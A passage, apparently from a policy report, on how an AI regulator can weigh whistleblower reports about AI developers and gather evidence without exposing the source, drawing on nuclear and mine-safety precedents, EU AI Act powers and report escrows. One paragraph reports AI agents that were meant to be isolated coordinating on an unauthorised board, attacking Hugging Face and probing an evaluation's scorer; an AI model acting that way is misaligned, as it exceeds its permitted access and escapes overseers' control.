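2. The authority confirms an unpublished detail about the test. It thinks that 75% of employees with a true report would know the detail, but only 15% of employees with a false one. The ratio is 75/15 = 5, and the odds become 30 to 7, or 81%.

The second ratio depends on how many people at the company knew the detail. Suppose it was common office talk, and 60% of employees with a false report would also have known it. The same statement from the source then gives a ratio of only 75/60 = 1.25, which makes the odds 7.5 to 7 and the probability 52%.

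The starting figure matters almost as much:

| Starting probability | If few people knew the detail | If it was common office talk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 22% |
| 30% | 81% | 52% |
| 50% | 91% | 71% |

Nobody can measure these ratios precisely, so the authority should try a range of values. If the conclusion depends on which reasonable value is used, the evidence is too weak to settle the matter. The calculation is still useful because the official has to consider how likely the same evidence would be if the report were false.

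The most common error is probably counting the same evidence twice. A detail that only employees know shows that the source is an employee, which the authority has already counted in the first step. The second ratio therefore excludes outsiders and compares employees who are right with employees who are wrong. Two reports that agree may also be only one piece of evidence if both authors heard the same rumour.

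Evidence can also lower the odds that a report is true. If the leaked memo uses a layout that the company had already abandoned, the authority might judge this half as likely in a true report as in a false one. The odds would then fall from 30:7 to 15:7, or from 81% to 68%. An official who records only the checks that support the report will be far too confident in it, which would be unfair to the developer.

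How likely a report must be to be true depends on what the authority plans to do with it. In *White*, the U.S. Supreme Court let police stop a car on weaker evidence than they would need for a search warrant, and an authority could use a similar scale. It can read published documents in response to almost any report. It might need a 50% probability that the report is true before sending a question that could put the source at risk, and a much higher one before a surprise inspection. A lower probability would be enough if the alleged danger could kill many people and the release was days away. The authority should record its estimate and reasons before it contacts the developer, so that it can't use what it finds later to excuse a weak decision.

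### Mistaken, malicious and planted reports

A report can be false even when its source is honest, and the authority should respond differently depending on what went wrong. The signs and tests below are inferences from how false reports could arise, and none is conclusive.

| What may be wrong | Signs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The source is exact about what she saw but unsure what it means | Ask a technical reviewer what else could have produced the result |
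| Partial knowledge | The account stops when she left the meeting or the project | Ask what happened next and who would know |
| Malice | The accusations go further than the evidence, and the story changes when the official asks for details | Set aside everything that rests on the source's word and see what is left |
| A planted detail | One striking fact reached her by a single route, and nobody at work acted on it | Ask how she learned it, and wait for any event it predicts |
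| A developer posing as a source | The sender reveals little and asks what the authority already knows | Ask for evidence that would harm the developer if it were true |

In the cyberattack example, the source could be honestly mistaken. The model might have scored 37.4% because a fault in the test let it see some of the answers, then scored 12% when the company fixed the fault and ran the test again. If the source saw only the first result, everything she says about run 7 would be correct, but she would be wrong that the model exceeded the limit. A technical reviewer could think of this explanation without knowing which company was involved, and the official could then ask the source whether anyone repeated the test.

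A source with partial knowledge may be right about everything she reports. For example, the model may have exceeded the limit, but the company may then have added safeguards she didn't know about. This is more likely at companies that restrict information by project, because each employee sees only part of a decision.

In at least 90% of Beri and Baker's 30 cases, the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. This figure probably overstates how often insiders understand what they see, because the sample consists of successful reports, which would rarely come from people who had misunderstood.

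A source should not lose her protection because of an honest mistake. Ganz and Koch recommend that the law protect anyone who reasonably believes her report is true, whatever her motive. Her belief would count as reasonable if someone with similar expertise would have shared it in her position.

A source's motive is also a poor test of whether the report is true. An engineer whom the company fired for objecting to a release may be angry and still report accurately. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample appeared to have moral reasons for reporting, often alongside other reasons. Between 20% and 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing. Such a person might tell the truth about her employer but play down her own role, so an official who catches her doing this should not dismiss the rest of the report.

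To find out whether a source is inventing things, it is usually better for the official to ask her for more detail about a claim the authority can check than to ask about something that doesn't exist, such as a second memo. An honest source would normally say she has never heard of the memo, while someone making up a story might go along with it. But a source who discovers the trick may stop trusting the authority.

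The hardest case is a false detail that a developer plants to find a leaker, because the source honestly believes it. Suppose a company suspects three employees and tells each a different launch date. One of them reports her date to the authority. If the authority then asks the company about "the launch on 9 June", the company knows who talked, and the authority has learned nothing about the launch.

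The official can ask the source who else mentioned the date and whether anyone is working towards it. Many people would be working towards a real launch date, but a planted one may have come up in only one conversation. He should tell her not to ask her colleagues about it, because that would also expose her. Until something else confirms the date, he should keep it out of every question and document that the developer might see, even if the rest of the report has been confirmed.

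If he concludes that the company planted the date, he still has no reason to reject her other claims. She passed on what she had heard, and she may have seen the failed test herself. But he should warn her immediately. The company probably suspects her already, and its only suspects may be the three people who received a date.

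## Gathering evidence from the developer without revealing that someone reported

Once a report looks credible enough to act on, the authority usually needs evidence that only the developer has. Asking for it reveals little if the authority would have asked anyway. The authority therefore first looks for an independent ground, meaning a reason to ask that would exist without the report, such as a yearly review or a public incident.

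Suppose, with made-up figures, that a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has reported it for hiding a test result. The authority then asks for that result. It always asks after a report, and otherwise it asks in 2% of routine reviews. Among 1,000 such developers, 50 would be asked because of a report and 19 (2% of the other 950) in a routine review. The developer should now put the chance that it has been reported at 50/69, or about 72%.

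| Routine reviews that include the question | Chance of a report, once the developer gets the question |
|---|---|
| 2% | 72% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

The developer will combine this estimate with what it knows about its staff. Suppose that if it knew someone had reported, it would be 60% sure that it was a particular employee. If the authority then asks a question that appears in 2% of routine reviews, the developer will be 43% sure that she has gone to the authority. If the question appears in half of routine reviews, the developer will be only 6% sure.

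Each follow-up question can increase the developer's suspicion that someone reported. If the developer initially puts the chance of a report at 5%, three unrelated questions that each appear in half of routine reviews raise that estimate to about 30%. The authority should therefore try to get everything it needs in one request.

The relevant rate is how often the authority asks the question as worded. An authority may ask about cyberattack tests in every review but almost never about "the cyber evaluation of 3 March". The developer also has to know the rate, so the authority should publish what its reviews cover. Even then, a developer that has hidden a result may start with an estimate well above 5% that someone has reported it, because it knows there is something to report.

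### Requests and inspections

The authority can make a request less revealing by sending it to every developer. Suppose there are five developers, each with a 5% chance of being the subject of a report, and the authority sends the request to all five whenever any of them is reported. It also sends the request to all five in 2% of rounds without a report. A developer that receives the request should then estimate about a 21% chance that it was reported, compared with 72% if the authority had asked it alone. With 30 developers, the chance would be about 6%.

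The drawback of asking all five developers is that four of them have to answer a question the authority didn't need to ask them, and the authority has to read all five answers. The question must also make sense for every developer. If only one company has a "launch review", using that phrase would reveal which company the authority is interested in.

Scheduled inspections give good cover because the developer expects them, but the developer can also prepare for them. An authority can instead draw the dates by lot and tell nobody outside the inspection team. It then has to keep to those dates, because developers will eventually notice if inspections repeatedly happen a week after somebody complains. With one inspection every three months, however, the average wait after a report would be about six weeks, which is far too long if the company is about to release a dangerous model.

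The authority can also request a whole class of records that includes the one it needs. In the invented cyberattack report, 20 people received a memo on 14 March about keeping a bad result from outside testers. Requesting "the memo of 14 March" would direct suspicion at those 20 people. The authority could instead request all documents since January about which results outside testers may see, which would cover the memo without revealing that the authority knew about it.

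Requesting a sample of evaluations hides the existence of a report much less well than requesting the whole class. Suppose a developer has run 600 evaluations and the authority asks for 30, making sure to include the one in the report. A random sample of 30 would contain that evaluation only 5% of the time. If the developer initially thought there was a 5% chance that someone had reported, seeing the sensitive evaluation on the list would raise its estimate to about 51%. Asking for all 600 avoids this, but someone then has to read or at least search them.

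The official should take copies of all the records he requests and read them on the authority's own machines. Many companies would rather give a regulator access to an online folder, but that lets the developer see which files he opened and how long he spent on each. If he requests 600 files to hide his interest in one, and then goes straight to that one, the request no longer hides what he was looking for.

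### Records that can confirm a report

AI developers produce many records automatically, often before anyone knows there will be a dispute. If such a record confirms the report, the authority no longer has to rely on the source's word and may never need to mention her.

| Allegation | Records that could confirm it | What they may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hid a bad test result | Evaluation logs, with the model version, date and score | Whether a fault in the test caused the score |
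| It trained a model that it did not declare | Training-run records and bills for computing | What the model can do |
| It released a model against its own rules | Release approvals and the results attached to them | What people agreed in conversation |
| Unauthorised people copied or used a model | Access logs | Who was actually using the account |
| It concealed a safety incident | Incident tickets and the messages linked to them | Incidents for which nobody opened a ticket |

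In the cyberattack example, the evaluation log would show whether the model completed 37.4% of the tasks, and whether it scored much lower after the company fixed a fault in the test. A request for every run of every cyberattack test would return both results, while a request for run 7 alone would expose the source and leave out any later run that explained the high score.

METR's review of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much investigators can learn from logs. In August it reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. No employee could have known these numbers from memory. METR was more cautious about motive, writing that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The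 attack was already public, so the review did not depend on anyone having spoken in confidence.

Logs are weaker evidence when the developer chooses which ones to hand over. An official can compare them with records that other departments or companies keep. For instance, a long training run should appear in the computing bills as well as in the research team's files. A gap in numbered test runs can also suggest that the developer withheld logs, although a run may be missing because it crashed.

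### Evidence from outside the developer

A cloud company that rents computers to the developer can often confirm when a large job ran and how many chips it used, but usually not how the model scored on a test. The cloud company may tell the developer about the request, because of a contract or because it owns part of the developer. Before making the request, the authority should find out whether it can legally order the cloud company to keep quiet.

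Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe devices that would record the data passing between AI chips, or the power the chips use, so that inspectors could check what a developer declares. They warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies.

Contractors and customers may also have useful documents. A business customer can show what the developer told it about safety, and a firm that carried out tests may have its own copy of the results. But anyone the authority asks might tell the developer about the request, and a small contractor with one big client has a strong reason to do so. If a contractor had only two people on the project, it may also infer from the authority's question that one of them made the report.

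If the authority can test the model itself, it can avoid asking anybody for evidence. The European Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise. If the AI Office regularly ran the same broad set of tests on every advanced model, one more cyberattack test would attract no attention. Testing won't help verify a report about what managers knew or decided.

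A newer option is to have outside evaluators who work inside the developer ask the questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to such arrangements in autumn 2026. These evaluators question the company every day for their own work, so another question about a test would look normal.

The authority should still be careful about asking evaluators for help. An evaluator who asks about a test because an official told him to no longer has an independent reason for asking, and he has to learn something about the report first. He also depends on the developer for access, and if it later found out, it might restrict all of its evaluators. It would be safer for the authority to request every evaluator's findings across all developers at regular intervals, and look for the reported problem there. The evaluators' agreements with developers would have to allow this, and it isn't clear from the published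 accounts whether they do.

The same dependence could exclude evaluators from official work. The European Commission has drafted rules for its investigations under the AI Act. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission would have to consider shared ownership, management and staff, as well as contracts, when judging whether an outside expert is independent. A firm under contract to OpenAI might therefore not qualify to evaluate OpenAI's models for the Commission, even though its staff know them best.

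### Interviewing everybody for the same length of time

Interviews are riskier than records because the developer usually knows who attended. Baker and colleagues list six ways to check whether developers keep to international rules, including staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. They consider interviews relatively simple, with plenty of precedents, but say it is unclear how well interviews would work, since people involved in a violation may lie without being caught.

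A source can also speak safely in an interview if everyone on the team has one of the same length. For example, an inspector might see each person alone for 30 minutes and ask the same opening questions. The source can use her time to explain where the evidence is, while a colleague uses his to talk about staffing. The developer sees only that both were in the room for 30 minutes. The inspector doesn't need to know beforehand which of them made the report.

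In the earlier example, 140 people could open the evaluation results, and interviewing each for half an hour would take 70 hours. Interviewing all 4,000 staff would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one inspector. Interviewing only the nine who fit every detail would take an afternoon, but it would show the developer the authority's list. Inspectors should therefore interview a group they might choose even without a report, such as everybody who works on evaluations.

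Keeping interviews the same length doesn't protect the source if they differ in other ways. An inspector who takes six pages of notes with the source and half a page with everyone else reveals her to anyone who sees him leave. He also shouldn't call her back alone for a second interview. If he has more questions, he can interview everyone in the group again or use the two-way mailbox.

A company lawyer may want to sit in on the interviews, which would prevent the source from speaking freely. Even if the law keeps him out, he can ask each employee afterwards what the inspector asked. The source then has to refuse, lie or reveal what she said. If everyone has agreed in advance to keep the interviews private, her refusal at least looks like everyone else's. Contractors and staff in other countries may not have to attend, and if some choose not to, those who do can stand out.

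### How the US nuclear regulator decides whether to ask

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has detailed rules for passing an allegation to the company concerned, called the licensee. NRC staff normally don't tell the licensee about an allegation until a review board has met to decide how to check it. The board usually meets within 30 days, according to the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), and includes a senior manager, an allegation coordinator and at least one other official.

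The board can order an inspection, ask another office for technical help, or send the licensee a request for information. It generally won't send a request if any of the following applies:

1. The agency can't give the licensee enough detail without compromising the source's identity, unless she has no objection and understands the risk.
2. The licensee could use what it learns to compromise an investigation or inspection.
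3. The allegation concerns senior managers or the people who would normally receive the request, so an independent answer is unlikely.
4. The information came from a federal or state agency that doesn't want the licensee to see it.

Staff must make all reasonable efforts to tell a known source before they send the request, and the board considers her view. These limits don't apply when the allegation raises what the agency calls an overriding safety issue. In that case, staff normally phone the licensee and confirm the matter in writing, and they don't have to wait for the source's reply.

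The request withholds the source's name but cites an allegation number, so the licensee learns that somebody has complained. That may be tolerable at a nuclear plant where hundreds of workers could have seen the same faulty valve, but it would be much riskier for a report about an AI evaluation that nine people knew about. The third condition would also rule out many reports about AI developers, since senior managers usually decide whether to release a model.

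When someone alleges deliberate wrongdoing, the board can ask the licensee for related information, such as its procedures, without asking about the alleged wrongdoing. It normally seeks information from the source and its own inspectors first. An AI authority could similarly ask a developer how it decides what outside testers may see, then compare the answer with the source's account of the memo.

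The agency's inspectors can also check an allegation during ordinary work. Its managers tell inspectors stationed at a plant about open allegations there, and tell visiting inspectors about open allegations in the areas they will inspect. The inspectors who check an allegation would not know who made it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*.

Critics have long thought that the agency is too quick to ask licensees about allegations. After a panel discussion in February 2009, POGO, a US watchdog group, urged it to refer "as few allegations as possible" to licensees. POGO accepted that this would need more staff and money, and that the licensee has to know about an immediate danger. Under the 2024 rules, staff should still request information from licensees "whenever possible and appropriate", because a licensee is responsible for safety and can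 reach the people, equipment and documents quickly. The same is true of an AI developer, and a small authority will be just as tempted to let the company investigate itself.

If the authority asks the developer to investigate, it should at least check how the developer did so. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a licensee to explain how it chose the number of people it interviewed, which questions it asked them, and whether its samples were large enough. These details can also show whether the developer is trying to identify the source. If it interviews only the three people who objected to a release, it probably is, whatever the authority asked it to look for.

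### How US mine inspectors hide the reason for a visit

The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) goes further to hide which part of an inspection responds to a complaint. Its *Hazardous Condition Complaint Procedures Handbook* (2020) tells inspectors to make every reasonable effort to investigate without compromising the source. They may check the complaint during another kind of inspection, visit other parts of the mine first, or come on a shift when the source isn't working. The handbook singles out small mines, where a machine's location may be enough to identify whoever complained about it.

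Inspectors also rewrite the complaint to remove names, angry language, unusual turns of phrase, and any work area, equipment or shift that would make someone easy to identify. If the complaint came from an identifiable miner or a miners' representative, the inspector must give the rewritten version to the mine's operator. The operator then knows that somebody complained, even if the inspector started at the other end of the mine. The handbook does not require this for anonymous complaints, so their existence is easier to hide.

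Whether MSHA warns a mine operator before an inspection depends on the danger. If a complaint may involve an imminent danger, MSHA immediately tells the operator and orders it to investigate, then sends an inspector as soon as possible. For other serious hazards, it sends an inspector as soon as possible without warning. A minor or technical problem can wait for the next inspection if a district manager agrees. An AI authority could use similar levels, ranging from a model that is about to help someone carry out an attack down to missing paperwork.

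Such rules can be hard to follow. An audit by the inspector general of MSHA's parent department (Department of Labor OIG, 2016) found that the agency's districts had developed different criteria for when to tell operators about imminent dangers. Two of the six districts the auditors visited had no target response times. MSHA issued the current handbook four years later.

A mine operator may repair a hazard before the inspector arrives, so the US Mine Safety and Health Administration records whether this happened and allows "could not be determined" as an answer. AI authorities need that option even more, because a developer can change a model's safeguards in minutes.

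### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

The EU AI Office depended on developers' goodwill until August 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its cyber models, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet led to access.

Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also interview employees during investigations (Financial Express, *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*). Companies with inadequate safeguards risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos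 von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains how the Office requests information under Article 91 of the Act. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

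The Office must state its purpose, which limits how much it can hide, but the stated purpose can be true without mentioning a report. For example, "to check whether providers of the most advanced models assess the risk of cyberattacks" would be accurate whether or not an insider had reported anything.

The first formal requests went out within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, dates them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported on the 26th that they had gone to recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

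Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The other went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the Office asked what access outside evaluators get and what developers do about the evaluators' recommendations.

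It is not clear how far the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler, who represents model providers, says that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for some other AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for giving the Office a misleading answer. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

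The Office had public grounds for its requests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests came only weeks after these incidents. The Office sent them because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No published account links the requests to an insider report.

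Broad rounds like this one can also help conceal a later report. Suppose a developer has told the Office that its outside testers see every result, and an employee then reports the memo about withholding one. The Office could ask every recipient, including the developer, to document its earlier answer. The developer would have no particular reason to suspect one of the memo's 20 readers.

If a company that builds products on the developer's model had already complained about that model, the Office could also truthfully base its questions on the complaint. But the developer might then retaliate against a customer who knew nothing about the insider, so the Office should ask the customer before using the complaint.

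### Legal challenges, false pretexts and deleted records

Broader requests are easier for the developer to challenge. A developer could argue that 600 evaluations are irrelevant to the stated purpose, or that copying them would reveal trade secrets. An authority that hides too much of its reasoning may also lose the evidence. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a request that the Commission had sent to HeidelbergCement in a competition case, because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely.

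Developers can also dispute whether the law applies at all. Some legal experts say the AI Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Office won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Many of the most serious insider reports may concern unreleased models. If an employee reported a dangerous model that had never left the company's computers, the Office might have no clear right to ask about it, and would have to base its questions on a model the company had already released.

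An independent reason for questioning a developer has to be real. An official who claims to be carrying out a yearly review when none exists is lying, and the developer may find out by asking a competitor. Every developer then has reason to treat a routine question as a sign that someone has talked. Some will start looking for the person, and a leak investigation can end in dismissal, as it did for three safety researchers at OpenAI.

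A real inspection can also cause trouble if officials use it mainly to look for something else. In 2011 the Commission inspected Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, over its electricity prices. It had told its inspectors beforehand about a separate complaint against one of the company's subsidiaries, and they also brought back documents about that complaint. The Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that this had violated the company's rights of defence, and annulled the two inspections that followed. MSHA's method of checking a complaint during another inspection could face the same objection in Europe. To avoid it, the authority should define the inspection's official subject broadly enough from the start to include the reported problem.

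Early questions also give a developer time to destroy evidence. A company may automatically delete chat messages after a few weeks and keep detailed logs for only a month or two. The authority should therefore start with the records that are easiest to lose and leave for later those that also exist elsewhere, such as computing bills. If one developer's logs are missing for exactly the week in question, the gap is also evidence, but it rarely shows what the logs contained.

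An order to preserve records shows the developer what the authority is interested in. An order to keep "all files on run 7" is as revealing as a request for them. Even a broad order, if sent to only one developer, alerts it that something is wrong. The developer's lawyers will also have to pass the order on to the staff who hold the files, quite possibly including the source and her manager.

Legislators could require every developer to keep evaluation logs, release approvals and incident tickets for, say, five years. Because the rule would apply to all developers at all times, it wouldn't reveal that someone had reported. Developers could also send the authority a digital fingerprint of each month's logs, which would expose any later change to a score without revealing the contents. This wouldn't catch a test that nobody logged.

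Without such a rule, the authority has to choose between asking for evidence quickly and concealing that someone reported. The draft EU procedure rules would let the Commission order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious harm, and both the NRC and MSHA tell the company immediately in an emergency. If the danger is less urgent and the records will still exist in three months, the authority can usually wait for the next routine review.

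## Deciding what to do when only a handful of people knew

Hiding the reason for a question protects a source much less when very few people could have prompted it. Suppose five people at a developer know that a safeguard failed its test, and one of them tells the authority. If the developer comes to believe that someone talked, each of the five starts with a 20% chance of being the source, and anyone who argued about the test will look more likely. The company may not need to identify the source to retaliate, because it can take all five off the project or let their contracts expire.

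When the candidate pool has three to ten people, the authority can consider six options in turn:

1. Ask the source what she would accept.
2. Wait until more people know the fact.
3. Act on a related matter that many more people know about.
4. Look for a second source.
5. Act openly, after arranging protection for the source.
6. Do nothing with the report for now.

Asking the source comes first because it costs almost nothing and her answer may rule out some of the other options.

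### What the source needs to know before she agrees

A source can give meaningful consent only to a particular step. If an official asks whether she minds the authority looking into her report, she will probably say she doesn't, and he will learn very little. He should instead show her the exact question the authority wants to ask, and tell her when it will go out and who at the developer is likely to read it.

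He should also tell her how large he thinks the pool is and how likely she is to be suspected. He might say, "Five people fit what you told us, and we think the company would suspect you first because you objected in writing." That is unpleasant to hear, but she can't weigh the risk if she knows only that the pool is "small". She may also correct his estimate, since she probably knows who else heard about the test.

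The official should explain which law protects her, if any, and what she would have to prove to use it. AIWI notes, for example, that the EU rules would require her only to have reasonable grounds to believe that her report was true. She should check this with her own lawyer, because the authority's lawyers represent the authority.

Then he has to tell her what he can't promise. The developer may correctly guess that she is the source whatever the authority does, a court may order the authority to hand over its files, and one of his colleagues may leak. The investigation may also find nothing. If the authority would act without her agreement in an emergency, she needs to know that before she gives any details, because she can't take them back.

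In most cases, the source needs more options than a single yes or no. She might let the authority ask about every safeguard test, but not single out the failed one until she has left the company in June. She should be free to change her mind until the authority sends the question. The intake officer should ask her, because the case handler wants the evidence and may pressure her without meaning to.

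As AIWI describes it, the AI Office's rule requires consent before giving third parties information that identifies the source. When only five people knew about the failed test, even an ordinary-looking question about it may identify the source, so the Office would be wise to treat such questions as needing consent.

The source's agreement doesn't cover the other four people who knew. The developer may suspect them too, and the authority can't ask for their agreement without revealing that someone made a report. The authority should consider the risk to them even when the source is willing to accept the risk to herself.

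### Anonymous sources and sources who don't reply

An official can't tell an anonymous source how suspicious she would look, because he doesn't know who she is. But he can use the two-way mailbox to send her a list of things to consider, such as whether she objected to the release, whether she opened the file at an unusual time, and how many others knew. She keeps her answers to herself and replies with one letter, so the authority learns her decision but hardly anything else about her. A means the authority may ask a broad question, B means it may also name the test, and C means it may do neither.

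His message should not repeat details of the report, in case her employer has found her login. The employer could also use the mailbox to consent in her name, so a sudden B after weeks of C is worth double-checking.

Many anonymous sources never reply. The authority can't treat a source's silence as consent, because she may have lost her login or changed her mind, or the company may have caught her.

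The simplest remedy is to ask on the reporting form what the authority may do if it can't reach her, using the same three letters. Without an instruction from her, it should assume she would accept only questions it could have asked anyway. It could also publish a reminder on the first of every month for everyone with an open case to check their inbox. Because the reminder appears every month, developers could learn nothing about any particular report from it.

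### Waiting, changing the subject or finding a second source

Some secrets reach more people in the normal course of work. For example, the result of a failed test may reach the launch team, the board or an outside evaluator. Suppose five people knew at first and 55 more find out, and the developer thinks each of the original five is six times as likely as a newcomer to have reported it. The total weight is 5 × 6 + 55 = 85, so each original member's share of the suspicion falls from 20% to 6/85, or about 7%.

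The source can tell the authority when more people know, but she shouldn't spread the news herself, because the developer may look into who did. The authority also has to keep the date of her report secret. If the developer learns that the report arrived when only five people knew, it can narrow its suspects to those five. While the authority waits, the danger continues and the developer's logs may expire.

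Something only five people know may also be part of a problem that 200 people know about. If staff have long complained that nobody keeps track of failed safeguards, the authority can investigate the record-keeping and require a list of every failed test in the past year. That list should include the test described in the insider's report. If the company omits it, the company has given the authority a false answer, which may be easier to prove than the original wrongdoing. The concern about record-keeping has to be real, though, for the same reasons that the stated reason for an inspection does.

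Looking for a second source can expose the first. If an official approaches one of the other four, that person learns that somebody talked, and may tell his manager. It is safer to invite staff at every developer to report failed safeguards. The source shouldn't recruit a colleague herself, because if he refuses, somebody at the company knows what she has done, and if he agrees, his account may no longer be independent of hers.

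### Acting openly or leaving the report alone

Sometimes a source would rather be known than suspected. The authority can then write to the developer to say that it has received a protected report, order the developer to keep the relevant records, and remind it of the law on retaliation. If the source agrees to be named in the letter, she also gains dated proof that her employer knew she had made the report, which a retaliation claim normally requires. The authority could also use the letter to warn the developer against punishing anyone else on the project, in case it thinks she had help.

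The source's protection has to be in place before the letter goes out. She may need an employment lawyer, an immigration lawyer if she is on a work visa, lawful copies of her performance reviews, and enough savings to live on for several months. Arranging this could take weeks, so the authority should start before it decides whether to act openly.

It can also be right not to act on a report. Missing paperwork for a model that the company has already withdrawn is probably not worth endangering five people's jobs. The authority should tell the source what it has decided and why, and set a date to review the file. It should also reopen the file if the pool of possible sources grows or someone else reports the same problem.

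### Information escrows

An information escrow can find a second source without anyone having to approach a colleague. A trusted third party holds each report and passes it on only when a matching one arrives. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed this mainly for sexual harassment, because victims are often reluctant to be the first to accuse someone. A person who puts a complaint in escrow doesn't know whether she is the first, but she knows it won't go forward alone. Investigators can also trust the second complaint more, since its author can't have copied a complaint that nobody had seen. She can still complain directly at any time.

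Ayres and Unkovic tested the idea with a simple model of harassment at a university. They chose its values by informally asking professors and students what seemed likely, so the results are not data about real complaints. In the model, the escrow raised a harassing professor's chance of being investigated from 27.3% to 31.2%. Nearly 75% of the complaints in escrow went unmatched, and that rose to 97.1% when the escrow required three complaints instead of two.

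The gain came from victims who would otherwise have stayed silent. When Ayres and Unkovic raised the assumed share of victims who would complain directly from 10% to 70%, the escrow slightly reduced the chance of an investigation, because some of these victims used the escrow instead. An authority should therefore avoid steering people into an escrow if they are already willing to report directly.

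Callisto, a US non-profit, built a report escrow for survivors of sexual assault. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) describe a version in which a lawyer can decrypt a report only after another user has named the same perpetrator. Callisto says that 15% of the entries in a two-year pilot found a match. A law firm's blog post, also called *Callisto*, puts the figure at about 1 in 40 survivors who opted in. The two figures may cover different periods or count different things, but by either one, most people had not yet been matched.

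An earlier version of Callisto ran at 13 universities. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) cites figures in which survivors who visited Callisto's website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't. People who look for such a website may already be more inclined to report, so the escrow may not account for the whole difference.

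For AI staff, the nearest equivalent is the online safe, or "information escrow", run by Psst, a non-profit that also finds lawyers for insiders. TIME, which covered the safe's launch in January 2025, explains that users pick their employer and the subject of their concern from menus, and Psst's lawyers then look for a match. If both people consent, Psst puts them in touch. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that staff were still doing the matching by hand in August 2025. Matched users can then approach a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist as a group. Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson told GIJN that the system had found at least one match.

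Gibson says whistleblowers she has worked with tended to fare better in groups. Psst represents several former Microsoft employees, and she told TIME that the company couldn't immediately identify who had supplied the information, so it couldn't go after one person. But the safe has weaknesses. A lawyer holds the decryption key, and somebody could sue Psst to get it. A developer could also ask a loyal employee to deposit a report and wait for Psst to introduce him to the real source.

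#### Why escrows suit small pools badly

A serial harasser may have many victims, each with her own experience to report, but a hidden test result has a limited number of witnesses, and they are the people the developer will suspect. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other people who knew independently has a 20% chance of reporting. With n others, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

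| People who knew, including the source | Chance of at least one more report | Chance of at least two more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 59% | 18% |
| 9 | 83% | 50% |

The fewer people who knew, the more a source needs someone else to report too, and the less likely it is that anyone will. If each of the others independently has a 5% chance of reporting instead of 20%, the chance of a second report falls to 34% when nine people knew and 10% when three did.

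The assumption of independence is probably also too optimistic, since people on one team share a manager and often the same mood. Suppose each person has a 35% chance of reporting in half of all teams and a 5% chance in the other half. The average is still 20%, but the chance of a second report when nine people knew falls from 83% to 65%. Baker and colleagues point out that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved in a violation. A developer with something to hide can limit involvement to a few people it trusts.

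Even when reports match, their sources may still be easy to identify. If only three people knew and two of them reported, a developer that picks one of the three at random has a two-in-three chance of picking a source. Arun and colleagues accept that one or two fellow accusers may be little better than none when someone accuses her employer, and suggest waiting for 50 or even 5,000, but neither threshold could ever be met if only five people knew.

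Looser matching would produce more matches. ASML, the Harvard lab that built the identity checks described earlier, also made a prototype for Psst that matches reports naming the same company and the same type of issue, such as "AI safety". But one person could choose that label to report a failed safeguard and another to report a stolen model, and neither report would corroborate the other.

Waiting can also cost a source money. The False Claims Act rewards people who sue on the US government's behalf over fraud, but Ayres and Unkovic note that only the first person to bring a claim has a right to the reward. A source whose report is waiting in escrow could lose that right to a colleague who sues directly.

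#### An escrow that no single organisation can open

Callisto's and Psst's users have to trust one organisation. Arun and colleagues designed an escrow run by several, which can open a report only if a majority of them cooperate. In outline, it works like this:

1. The source registers under her real name, ideally when she joins the company, so that the date reveals nothing about a later report.
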